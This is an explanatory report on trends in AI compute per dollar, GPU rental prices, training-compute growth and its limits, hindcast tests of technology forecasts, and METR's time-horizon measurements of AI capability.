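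The growth was only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly 100% a year. A trend fitted to the first six quarters would have given a doubling time of twelve years. Growth sped up when buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its next generation of chips, Blackwell. By the end of 2025, two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for nearly 80% of spending, and the GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Individual chips' performance per dollar improved little after launch. The H100's rose about 25% over the three years because of price cuts and general inflation.

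So the 49% mostly reflects a single change of chip generation during the period. Epoch's table also implies that the average rose by only about 2.5% between the last two quarters of 2025, after most buyers had switched. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is about 40% a year. The 90% interval comes from resampling twelve quarters, so it cannot show how much the next generation of chips will improve on this one.

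A comparison over a longer period gives the figure some support. According to Epoch, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold over about nine years, doubling every 1.7 years. But the comparison uses two selected chips and their best advertised speeds, and several measurement choices affect the result.

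### Precision, margins and advertised speeds

The first of these is how many bits a chip uses to store each number. A chip can process shorter numbers faster, and AI training still works despite their lower precision. Epoch's 2022 study, Coyle and Hampton, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) all count calculations on 32-bit numbers. Our World in Data notes that modern AI training typically uses lower precision, so it may run faster than the chart suggests.

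The choice of numerical precision and operation can greatly affect the measured doubling time. Epoch cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal in which compute per dollar doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every 3.0 years at 16 bits, and every 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch distrusted the last figure because it came from only nine chips. In Epoch's own dataset, the 91 chips with 16-bit data improved about as fast as the rest.

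For the series of chips sold, Epoch multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that halves its precision and doubles its speed gets the same score as before. This keeps lower precision from inflating the trend, but it also leaves out a real gain for any developer who can use the lower precision. That gain is limited, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and only two more are possible after that.

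Sellers' profit margins also complicate the series, because it uses what each chip's owner paid. Nvidia's customers pay its margin, whereas Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay manufacturers, whose margins are usually lower. This is part of the reason Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 times as high per dollar as an H100. If buyers had moved a fifth of their spending at the end of 2025 from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, the average would have risen by about 30% without any chip getting better. A similar shift may be happening, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

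Performance is the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Real speed depends on the software, the memory and the connections between chips, and a faster processor is idle more often if they don't keep up. Prices cover the chip or the card it sits on, but not the server, the building or the electricity. The price of renting a working machine might be a better measure for someone planning a training run.

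### Rental prices rose in 2026

Rents for existing chips fell for most of three years and then rose sharply. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar bought 28% less computation at the March price than at the October price. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, surveys more than a hundred companies that buy or sell GPU rentals. It also sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has a stake in the market.

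The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* goes back to early 2023, when one-year H100 contracts cost about $3.05. By April 2026 the price had fallen to about $2.40, so renters got only about 27% more computation per dollar than three years earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

Later figures come from different indexes and don't continue that series. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the average completed rental of an H100 from specialist cloud companies cost $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% in a month, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Since January, rents have risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher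 Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

The B200 figure counts most against a forecast of cheaper computing, because it means renters could not escape the increase by moving to newer hardware. If the figure is right, the increase cancelled about two years of improvement at 49% a year. But the figure comes from an investor citing a data company, and large AI developers mostly rent on multi-year contracts, whose prices move less.

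Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal to demand for AI coding agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Supply also tightened as contract prices for two common types of computer memory were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators postponed new installations.

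*AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that more efficient chips and software were still cutting computing costs sharply, while total spending climbed because use was growing even faster. Greater efficiency makes computation cheaper to produce, but owners can charge more for it during a shortage. Rents may fall again when supply catches up. But a forecast of how much training a given budget will buy has to account for the shortage, which an exponential fitted to chip specifications leaves out.

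Better price data may soon be available. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reported that the exchange operator CME would list futures contracts on the rental prices of H100 and B200 chips. Futures prices would show what traders expect an hour on each chip to cost in later months.

### How much of training compute comes from cheaper chips

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. The largest known run, which produced xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

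If compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, other causes must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4 in the annual growth of training compute. This figure is approximate because the rates for compute per dollar and training compute cover different periods. Larger budgets, longer runs and better use of the chips all contribute. Epoch estimates that the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, so higher spending accounts for nearly all of the remainder. Measured in doublings, cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute.

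Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute into its physical sources. Since 2018, training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year. Over the same period, the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. In a small sample of 22 models, the share of their chips' peak speed that developers used also rose about 1.1-fold a year. These factors don't multiply exactly to the total because some data are missing. Chip prices have also risen, so faster chips don't necessarily make computation cheaper.

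The table shows how the doubling time would change if parts of this growth stopped. The rates are Epoch's, and the last column is based on each rate continuing for five years.

| What happens | Growth a year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors continue | 5× | 5.2 months | 3,100-fold |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 6.5 months | 580-fold |
| Training compute grows only as fast as the computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5× | 9 months | 98-fold |
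| Spending on each run stays level | 1.49× | 21 months | 7-fold |

The difference between the first and last rows is much larger than the differences between estimates of compute per dollar. Even if compute per dollar grew at the rate of Huang's law, a constant budget would buy only about 25 times as much training compute after five years.

Estimates of growth in training compute, like the price series, depend on choices about data. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending. In a separate study of the largest models, Epoch AI found that growth slowed once runs passed about 10^22 operations, possibly because they then needed large dedicated clusters. That study left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used enormous amounts of computation to simulate games. Including them would have made growth look faster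 before their release and slower afterwards.

### How much longer runs can get

Of the factors behind the growth, the length of runs has the clearest limit. Suppose a developer wants a model by a certain date. A run of L years has to start L years before then, with the chips and methods available at the time. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

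L · e^(−gL).

This is greatest when L = 1/g. A longer run does more computation but starts earlier, with worse equipment and methods, and when L exceeds 1/g the loss is larger than the gain.

Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. Effective compute per dollar therefore grows by a factor of about 4.05 a year, which gives a continuous growth rate g of 1.40 per year and a best training run length of 8.6 months. Run lengths have been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and on that trend would reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If progress were faster, developers would gain more by waiting to start, so the best length would be shorter and runs would reach it sooner.

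The limit is economic, and developers can exceed it. They can also add new chips in the middle of a run, or make up for a shorter run with a larger cluster, though a larger cluster requires a larger budget.

### How long budgets can keep growing

Individual companies' budgets are still growing at about the required pace. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. If both rates continued, each company would be spending $1 trillion a year by around the start of 2029. Epoch AI says worldwide capital expenditure on AI is now approaching that amount.

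So far the leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A 25% share can grow fourfold at most, and it would reach that limit in two years if their computing power grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold. A single training run could keep growing for somewhat longer, because final runs account for a minority of developers' research computing, according to a March 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Developers could make the final run bigger by cutting experiments, though experiments are how they find better methods.

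Once that share stops rising, training compute depends on how many chips the world produces. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before the next generation of chips. With compute per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year, sustaining the 2.5-fold rate requires spending to grow about 1.7-fold a year, which would turn $1 trillion a year into nearly $5 trillion within three years.

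Large technology companies have paid for much of the expansion from their own income, but this is becoming harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing their spending, they would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plans and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, though it could still become a limit in a few years. Epoch AI also gives the usual reasons to expect growth to slow as AI companies approach the size of the world's largest firms, with annual revenue growth falling from threefold to twofold, then to 50% and eventually to 20 or 30%.

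Training compute could plausibly keep growing by a factor of 3.4 a year until about 2028, since developers have room to take a larger share of chips and investors are still willing to pay. It is hard to see how that rate could last ten years, because training compute would have to grow by a factor of about 200,000.

### Limits on the chips and their power supply

The heat that stopped clock speeds from rising also limits how fast compute per dollar can improve. Until about 2004, a chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on its number of transistors, a pattern called Dennard scaling, so designers could fit twice as many transistors into the same area without making the chip hotter. They no longer can, and Coyle and Hampton see signs that the doubling of transistor counts is slowing too.

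GPUs have partly escaped the limit by doing more calculations in parallel and using circuits specialised for AI, but their energy efficiency has improved fairly slowly. Human Progress quotes a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, in which performance grew by a factor of 2.5 each year while power requirements doubled. Performance per watt therefore grew about 25% a year, doubling roughly every three years. Epoch's 2022 study cites a similar result from Sun and colleagues, who found a doubling every three to four years across more than 4,000 GPUs.

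At that rate, fivefold annual growth in training compute would require about four times as much power each year once runs stopped getting longer. According to Epoch's dashboard, today's largest AI data centers need close to one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. In the supercomputer study's extrapolation, the largest system in 2030 would need nine gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers can spread a run over several sites, which makes the power easier to find but does not reduce the total.

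Computing power at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, but if the largest site kept doubling every seven months from late 2026, it would reach about six million by then. Another site may overtake Hyperion, so this shortfall is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

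Manufacturing capacity is a separate limit. In 2025, there were enough processors for AI chips, but production was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. By spring 2026, SemiAnalysis also reported a shortage of advanced production capacity at TSMC, which manufactures the processors. New factories can relieve these shortages but cannot reduce the heat that a transistor produces.

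## How trend forecasts perform on data they have not seen

Most published doubling times come with an interval that shows how precisely the data determine the average past pace, not how much the pace might change. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), for example, uses data up to 2021 and gives an interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years for graphics chips. If that pace continued, compute per dollar would grow between 13-fold and 22-fold in ten years. This range does not account for a change in pace, and researchers who have tested such forecasts against later data find much larger errors.

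### Good fits that failed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes several trends that were close to exponential for decades and then changed. The capacity of DRAM chips, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 to 2006 it doubled every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled only once. Someone who extended the old trend in 1998 would have expected a 256-fold gain by 2010, but the actual gain was about 32-fold.

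Clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book still showed them climbing until 2016, because it relied on the industry's 2002 roadmap. The cost of hard-drive storage fell exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. No one could have predicted the floods from the price data. Prices rose, then stayed comparatively flat.

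A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well, partly because an extra constant can improve the fit by matching chance variation in the data that won't recur. The forecast then gets worse.

In a hindcast, the researcher picks a past date, fits the model only to data from before that date, forecasts the following years and compares the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this from every possible starting date, for many technologies, shows how large the errors usually are. Hindcasting is still easier than real forecasting, because researchers choose which technologies to include after seeing how they turned out.

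### Six rival laws

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran the largest early test of this kind in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies, computer hardware and beer. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor, and compared six formulas for how that cost falls.

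The best-known rival to a fixed doubling time is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. It relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

y = B · x^(−w),

where y is the cost of a unit, x is cumulative production, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), however long the doubling takes. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. Another formula, from Goddard, uses only the current year's production, on the theory that large factories make things more cheaply.

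| Formula | What the cost depends on | Result in hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
| Wright with a lag | cumulative production up to the year before | about as good |
| Exponential | time | close behind, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | this year's production | worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | this year's production and earlier production | worst at long range |
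| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | dropped because of large, erratic errors |

The last row is the clearest warning against judging a model by its fit. Nordhaus's formula combines the exponential with Wright's law, and it fitted past data well. Its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. (Nordhaus himself had warned about the difficulty of separating the two causes.)

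To score the other five, they took the logarithm of actual cost divided by forecast cost, ignored its sign and took the square root. This root error started at about 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast. In ordinary ratios, a typical forecast was wrong by about 10% after one year, 50% after ten years and a factor of nearly three after twenty.

These averages include many slow-moving technologies, such as aluminium and beer, so they make computer forecasts look more reliable than they are. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. How erratic a technology has been therefore matters much more to a forecaster than the choice between Wright's law and an exponential.

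### Why time and production are hard to tell apart

Wright's law and the exponential performed almost equally well, although they imply different causes of progress. Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 how this could happen. If cost falls exponentially at rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, eliminating time from the two equations gives Wright's law exactly, with w = m/g.

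If a technology's cost halves every two years and its cumulative production doubles every year, cost falls 29% with each doubling of production. Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, then both fit the record perfectly, so we can't tell from it which is right. Nagy and colleagues found that nearly all the technologies they studied were close to this case. Production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured exponent in Wright's law, w, was close to m/g, the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of production.

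The formulas give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. In the example, suppose cumulative production starts doubling every two years instead of every year. Cost would then halve every four years under Wright's law, but still every two years under the exponential. A forecaster who thinks production drives progress should therefore expect the AI chip boom to speed up improvements in compute per dollar, and an end to the boom to slow them down. Moore's law depended on research effort in a similar way, since its steady doubling time also required that effort to keep growing exponentially.

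Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, examined the problem more closely using data on 51 products. They showed mathematically that the two methods have the same expected error if production grows at a constant rate. Wright's law gains an advantage when production growth fluctuates, because the fluctuations make it easier to estimate how cost responds to production. In most of their data, production grew too smoothly for this to help much.

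Lafond and colleagues also tested Wright's law using the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. For a forecast that assumes business as usual, they found the exponential trend just as good and more convenient. Wright's law is more useful for asking what would happen if a government or company deliberately made more of something, but only if production causes costs to fall. The causation may partly run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues also cite research by Magee and others on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

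### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a different model to estimate how wrong an exponential forecast is likely to be. Let y now be the logarithm of a technology's cost. They assumed that

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. This is a random walk with drift. As in Roodman's model of world output, shocks accumulate, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended.

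The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average past rate. If the forecaster has m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error in y is

K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds K² to the variance, so τ years add τK². The second term comes from not knowing the true drift. The estimated drift is the average of m past yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that variance by τ². The second term is larger when the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back.

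Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for each forecast so that they could make 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast range about as fast as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every range. The likely reason is that shocks in neighbouring years were related, so a good year tended to follow a good year.

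They therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. The variance becomes K² · A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m).

With θ set to 0.63, the formula closely matched the errors at nearly every range, and also the proportions of small and large errors. Farmer and Lafond had chosen 0.63 to match the errors, so matching the average error was not an independent test. The match across twenty ranges was more impressive, because adjusting one number could not guarantee it. When they estimated θ from the individual series, they got only 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. They could not say whether the model was correctly specified.

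Increasing m, the amount of past data used for each forecast, from 4 to 16 reduced errors about as much as the formula predicted. Trends therefore did change, but not often enough to make old data useless. This is reasonably good evidence for using exponential forecasts over about ten years, provided they include a realistic range of uncertainty.

The evidence is weaker for longer forecasts. More than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the full record. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the 1970s could not have known to leave it out, so the test probably understates the risk that progress will stop. Only four of the remaining 53 technologies were hardware,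 and most were chemicals.

### A two-year doubling time as a ten-year range

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K, the measure of unpredictability, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Forecasters can use this relationship to put a range on a forecast that compute per dollar will double every two years.

The inputs are:

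- a yearly improvement of 0.347 in natural logarithms, which is a doubling every two years;
- a volatility K of 0.283, from the relationship above;
- thirty past yearly changes, so m = 30;
- a carry-over θ of 0.63;
- a forecast ten years ahead, so τ = 10.

The central forecast is five doublings, a 32-fold increase. The formula gives a standard deviation of 1.39 in the natural logarithm, so an error of one standard deviation is a factor of four. The table shows the resulting ranges and how they change with each input.

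| Inputs | Middle half of outcomes | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 13- to 82-fold | 2- to 490-fold |
| Volatility of transistor costs (0.24) | 14- to 71-fold | 3- to 320-fold |
| Volatility of DRAM costs (0.38) | 9- to 110-fold | 0.8- to 1,200-fold |
| No carry-over of shocks (θ = 0) | 16- to 64-fold | 4- to 240-fold |
| Unlimited past data | 14- to 72-fold | 3- to 340-fold |

In the first row, the chance that the outcome falls within a factor of two of the central forecast is only about 38%. The 95% range covers average doubling times from 13 months to more than nine years. More past data wouldn't narrow this range much, because most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks.

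Growth in computing has varied about as much as these wide ranges suggest. Nordhaus's growth rates imply that compute per dollar rose about 9-fold between 1975 and 1985 and about 1,700-fold between 1985 and 1995. The example assumes that compute per dollar is as volatile as other technologies that improve at the same pace. If the chip industry's roadmap made progress steadier, the range should be somewhat narrower.

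### The 2023 refit of Kurzweil's curve

Forecasts published in advance are a stricter test because nobody can adjust them afterwards. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes such a forecast. It adds a 2023 graphics card, the $270 AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's century-long chart of compute per dollar and fits a double exponential. The fit gives a current doubling time of 0.93 years, which would continue to shrink. The post projects a gain of roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about 10-fold from an ordinary exponential.

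Like Kurzweil, the author expected new kinds of hardware to replace old ones, so a doubling time of two or three years fitted only to graphics chips would not account for whatever comes after them. The author also claimed that anyone making ten-year exponential forecasts during the past century would have been "consistently wrong" because progress was always faster than expected. Nordhaus's figures contradict this. The growth rates he estimated fell from each decade to the next between 1945 and 1985, so forecasts that extended the previous decade's rate would have been too high three times in a row.

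The 1,000-fold projection was also less exact than the 0.93-year doubling time suggests, since a constant doubling time of that length gives about 180-fold growth in seven years. To reach 1,000-fold, the doubling time would have to fall to about half a year by 2030, unless part of the gain came from hardware catching up with a trend it had already fallen below. When commenters asked about the calculation and how the model would do in a backtest, the author called it "an eyeballed curve fit" and said the 1,000-fold figure was approximate, but guessed the gain would be at least 100-fold.

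One commenter, an AI researcher and former chip designer, thought progress was slowing. Using a list of notably cheap machines, he calculated that compute per dollar took six years from 1997 to rise 100-fold, nine years to do so again, and eleven years the next time. The doubling time therefore lengthened from about 11 months to 16 and then 20.

A first check is now possible with Epoch's series of AI chips sold, which covers 2.75 years, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025.

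| Forecast or measurement | Doubling time | Gain over 2.75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 refit of Kurzweil's curve | 0.93 years, shrinking | at least 7.8-fold |
| Epoch's 2022 trend, all graphics chips | 2.46 years | 2.2-fold |
| Epoch's 2022 trend, chips used in machine learning | 2.07 years | 2.5-fold |
| AI chips sold, measured | 2.1 years | 2.5-fold |

According to Epoch AI, the chips sold in early 2023 delivered about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar, and those sold in late 2025 delivered about 1.4 × 10^12. The exponential forecasts were close, and the refitted curve was too high by a factor of about three. (Epoch's fitted doubling time of 1.7 years would make the gain about threefold, which does not change the ranking.)

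The comparison isn't exact because the measures differ. Kurzweil plotted individual machines, and the post added a consumer graphics card. Epoch's 2022 trends count 32-bit calculations, while its later series averages over the chips sold and adjusts for precision. A developer who also halved the number of bits would have gotten about five times as many operations per dollar. Halving it twice would have given about ten times as many, more than the refitted curve required. A later self-review of *Trends in GPU price-performance* on the Alignment Forum called the 2022 result accurate "in a narrow technical sense" but possibly misleading, because it measured 32-bit performance.

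The post's speed figures also depend on numerical precision. Its table listed Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 83 trillion operations per second, but a commenter replied that the card's specialised circuits could do 661 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Whoever tests the 2030 forecast will have to decide which figure to count, and the two differ by a factor of about eight, or three doublings.

The measured gain also depends on the supplier. Going from Nvidia's H100 at its early 2023 price to Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 gives about a 7.4-fold gain on Epoch's measure, nearly what the refitted curve required, but part of that gain comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin.

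Even without these difficulties, 2.75 years would be too short to rule out the curve. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the shortfall is just under two standard deviations with the volatility used above. It is less than one with the higher volatility they would expect for a technology improving as fast as the post claimed. The result favours the exponential forecasts, but they could have been right by luck over such a short period.

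The post's author had acknowledged that no new kind of computing might arise to bring progress back to the curve, and that 2023 might mark the end of the trend. But the author didn't want to bet against a curve that had lasted 123 years, and expected new hardware designs and cheaper manufacturing to help. In the comments, the author added that prices could fall quickly even if chips got faster only slowly.

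Chip prices have some room to fall. One commenter cited reports that Nvidia's profit margins were 80 to 90% of the selling price, so competition could make its chips several times cheaper. But such a drop could happen only once, and the former chip designer pointed out that AMD, which made the card on the post's chart, had earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023, so it had little room to cut prices.

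A new kind of hardware is possible, as the jump in the 1940s shows. But defending the curve on those grounds allows any period of slow progress to count as a wait for the next technology. The 2030 date limits how long that defense can last. Compute per dollar had grown 2.5-fold by the end of 2025, so reaching 1,000-fold on schedule would require another 400-fold gain in a little over four years, or a doubling about every six months.

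## Doubling times measured for AI capability

Published doubling times for AI capability range from about three to eight months. Nearly all are for the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete.

### A scale with a true zero

A quantity can meaningfully double only if its scale has a true zero. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Celsius is still an interval scale, meaning that each degree represents the same change in temperature, but most measures of AI capability lack even this property. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that just calling a new model a big leap requires an interval scale, and he thinks no measure of AI capability provides one.

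A score of zero means only that a system answered no questions correctly on that particular test. A system that improves from 45% to 90% has doubled its score and can never double it again. On a harder test, the same improvement might raise the score from 2% to 30%, a fifteenfold increase.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one number. Epoch AI uses the pattern of scores to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each system is, then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Those values are a convention, and if Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50, the same progress would be a rise of 67% rather than 15%. The best score has recently risen steadily, by about 14 to 15 points a year, but this doesn't give a doubling time because percentage changes depend on the values chosen.

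Task length, measured by the time a person needs, has a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. We can therefore ask how long it takes for the length of the longest task AI systems can complete to double. Such a doubling doesn't imply that the systems are twice as capable, or that every doubling is equally hard to achieve.

### What doubling the compute buys

Scaling laws relate a language model's performance to the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from and its training compute. They measure performance by the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next in a text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted such a law to more than 400 models. If the developer splits the compute well between a larger model and more text, their result comes to roughly

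loss = 1.69 + k/C^0.15,

where C is training compute and k is a constant. The 1.69 remains however much compute the developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. Doubling C reduces the rest by about 10%. Halving it takes about 100 times as much compute, or almost three years at the recent fivefold annual growth.

Small reductions in loss can still matter a great deal for long tasks. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, each with the same small chance, e, of a fatal mistake. The system then completes a chain of about 0.69/e steps half the time, so the length it can manage doubles whenever e halves. If e fell in proportion to the reducible part of the loss, task length would also take almost three years to double.

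The measured length of tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled in months. Either better data and training methods account for much of this growth, or the mistakes that cause tasks to fail become rarer much faster than the training loss falls. Nobody has a formula that converts a doubling time for compute into one for capability, so researchers have to measure capability directly.

### How METR builds a time horizon

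METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its method in March 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times people on each task. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

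The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a March analysis of the method. It is equivalent to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task for a person, and h and β are constants estimated separately for each system. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

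A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the system usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success on a particular five-hour task can also be well above or below even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original task set. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

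The people METR times also know less about the task than an employee who has worked on the same code for a year, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for that employee. One of the method's main authors wrote for METR (2026) in January that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

### Three doubling times from one dataset

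In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The doubling time depended heavily on which models METR included. The last column below extends each trend to the end of 2027, starting from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth a year | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
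|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 80 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 310 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 2,150 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, these projections are two weeks, almost eight weeks and slightly more than a year. The choice of starting year changes the projection by a factor of 27, while the interval around Opus 4.5's own horizon, 170 to 729 minutes, spans a factor of about four.

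Changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023, from 165 days on the old set to 131 on the new one. METR's new estimates were 35% and 57% lower for two early versions of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new set an improvement, but nobody knows which set better represents the work people care about.

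Growth was also uneven within the period. These figures use METR's values for five models and the dates of their release.

| From | To | Horizon, minutes | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.5 to 3.6 | almost no growth |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 3.6 to 5 | 13 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 to 60 | 80 days |
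| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 60 to 320 | 113 days |

Each horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the individual rows are rough. Together, they look more like a slow period, a burst and then a somewhat slower period than a doubling time that shrinks steadily. The trend from 2024 onward starts just before the burst, which helps explain why it is the steepest of the three.

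### Exponential or faster

In its original paper, METR tested the shape of the trend using models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejected a logistic curve, because growth in the horizon showed no sign of slowing and small changes in early data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

That test predates most of the growth in 2025. A constant doubling time over the whole period is now harder to defend, since the doubling time is 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023, against 197 days for the full series. The faster recent pace could reflect either a single change of pace or continuing acceleration. The long record of compute per dollar raised the same difficulty, because both patterns fit it about equally well.

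Part of the burst may also come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length for people doubles. Fithian estimated that relationship from the data, using a method from educational testing that infers each question's difficulty from who gets it right. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes.

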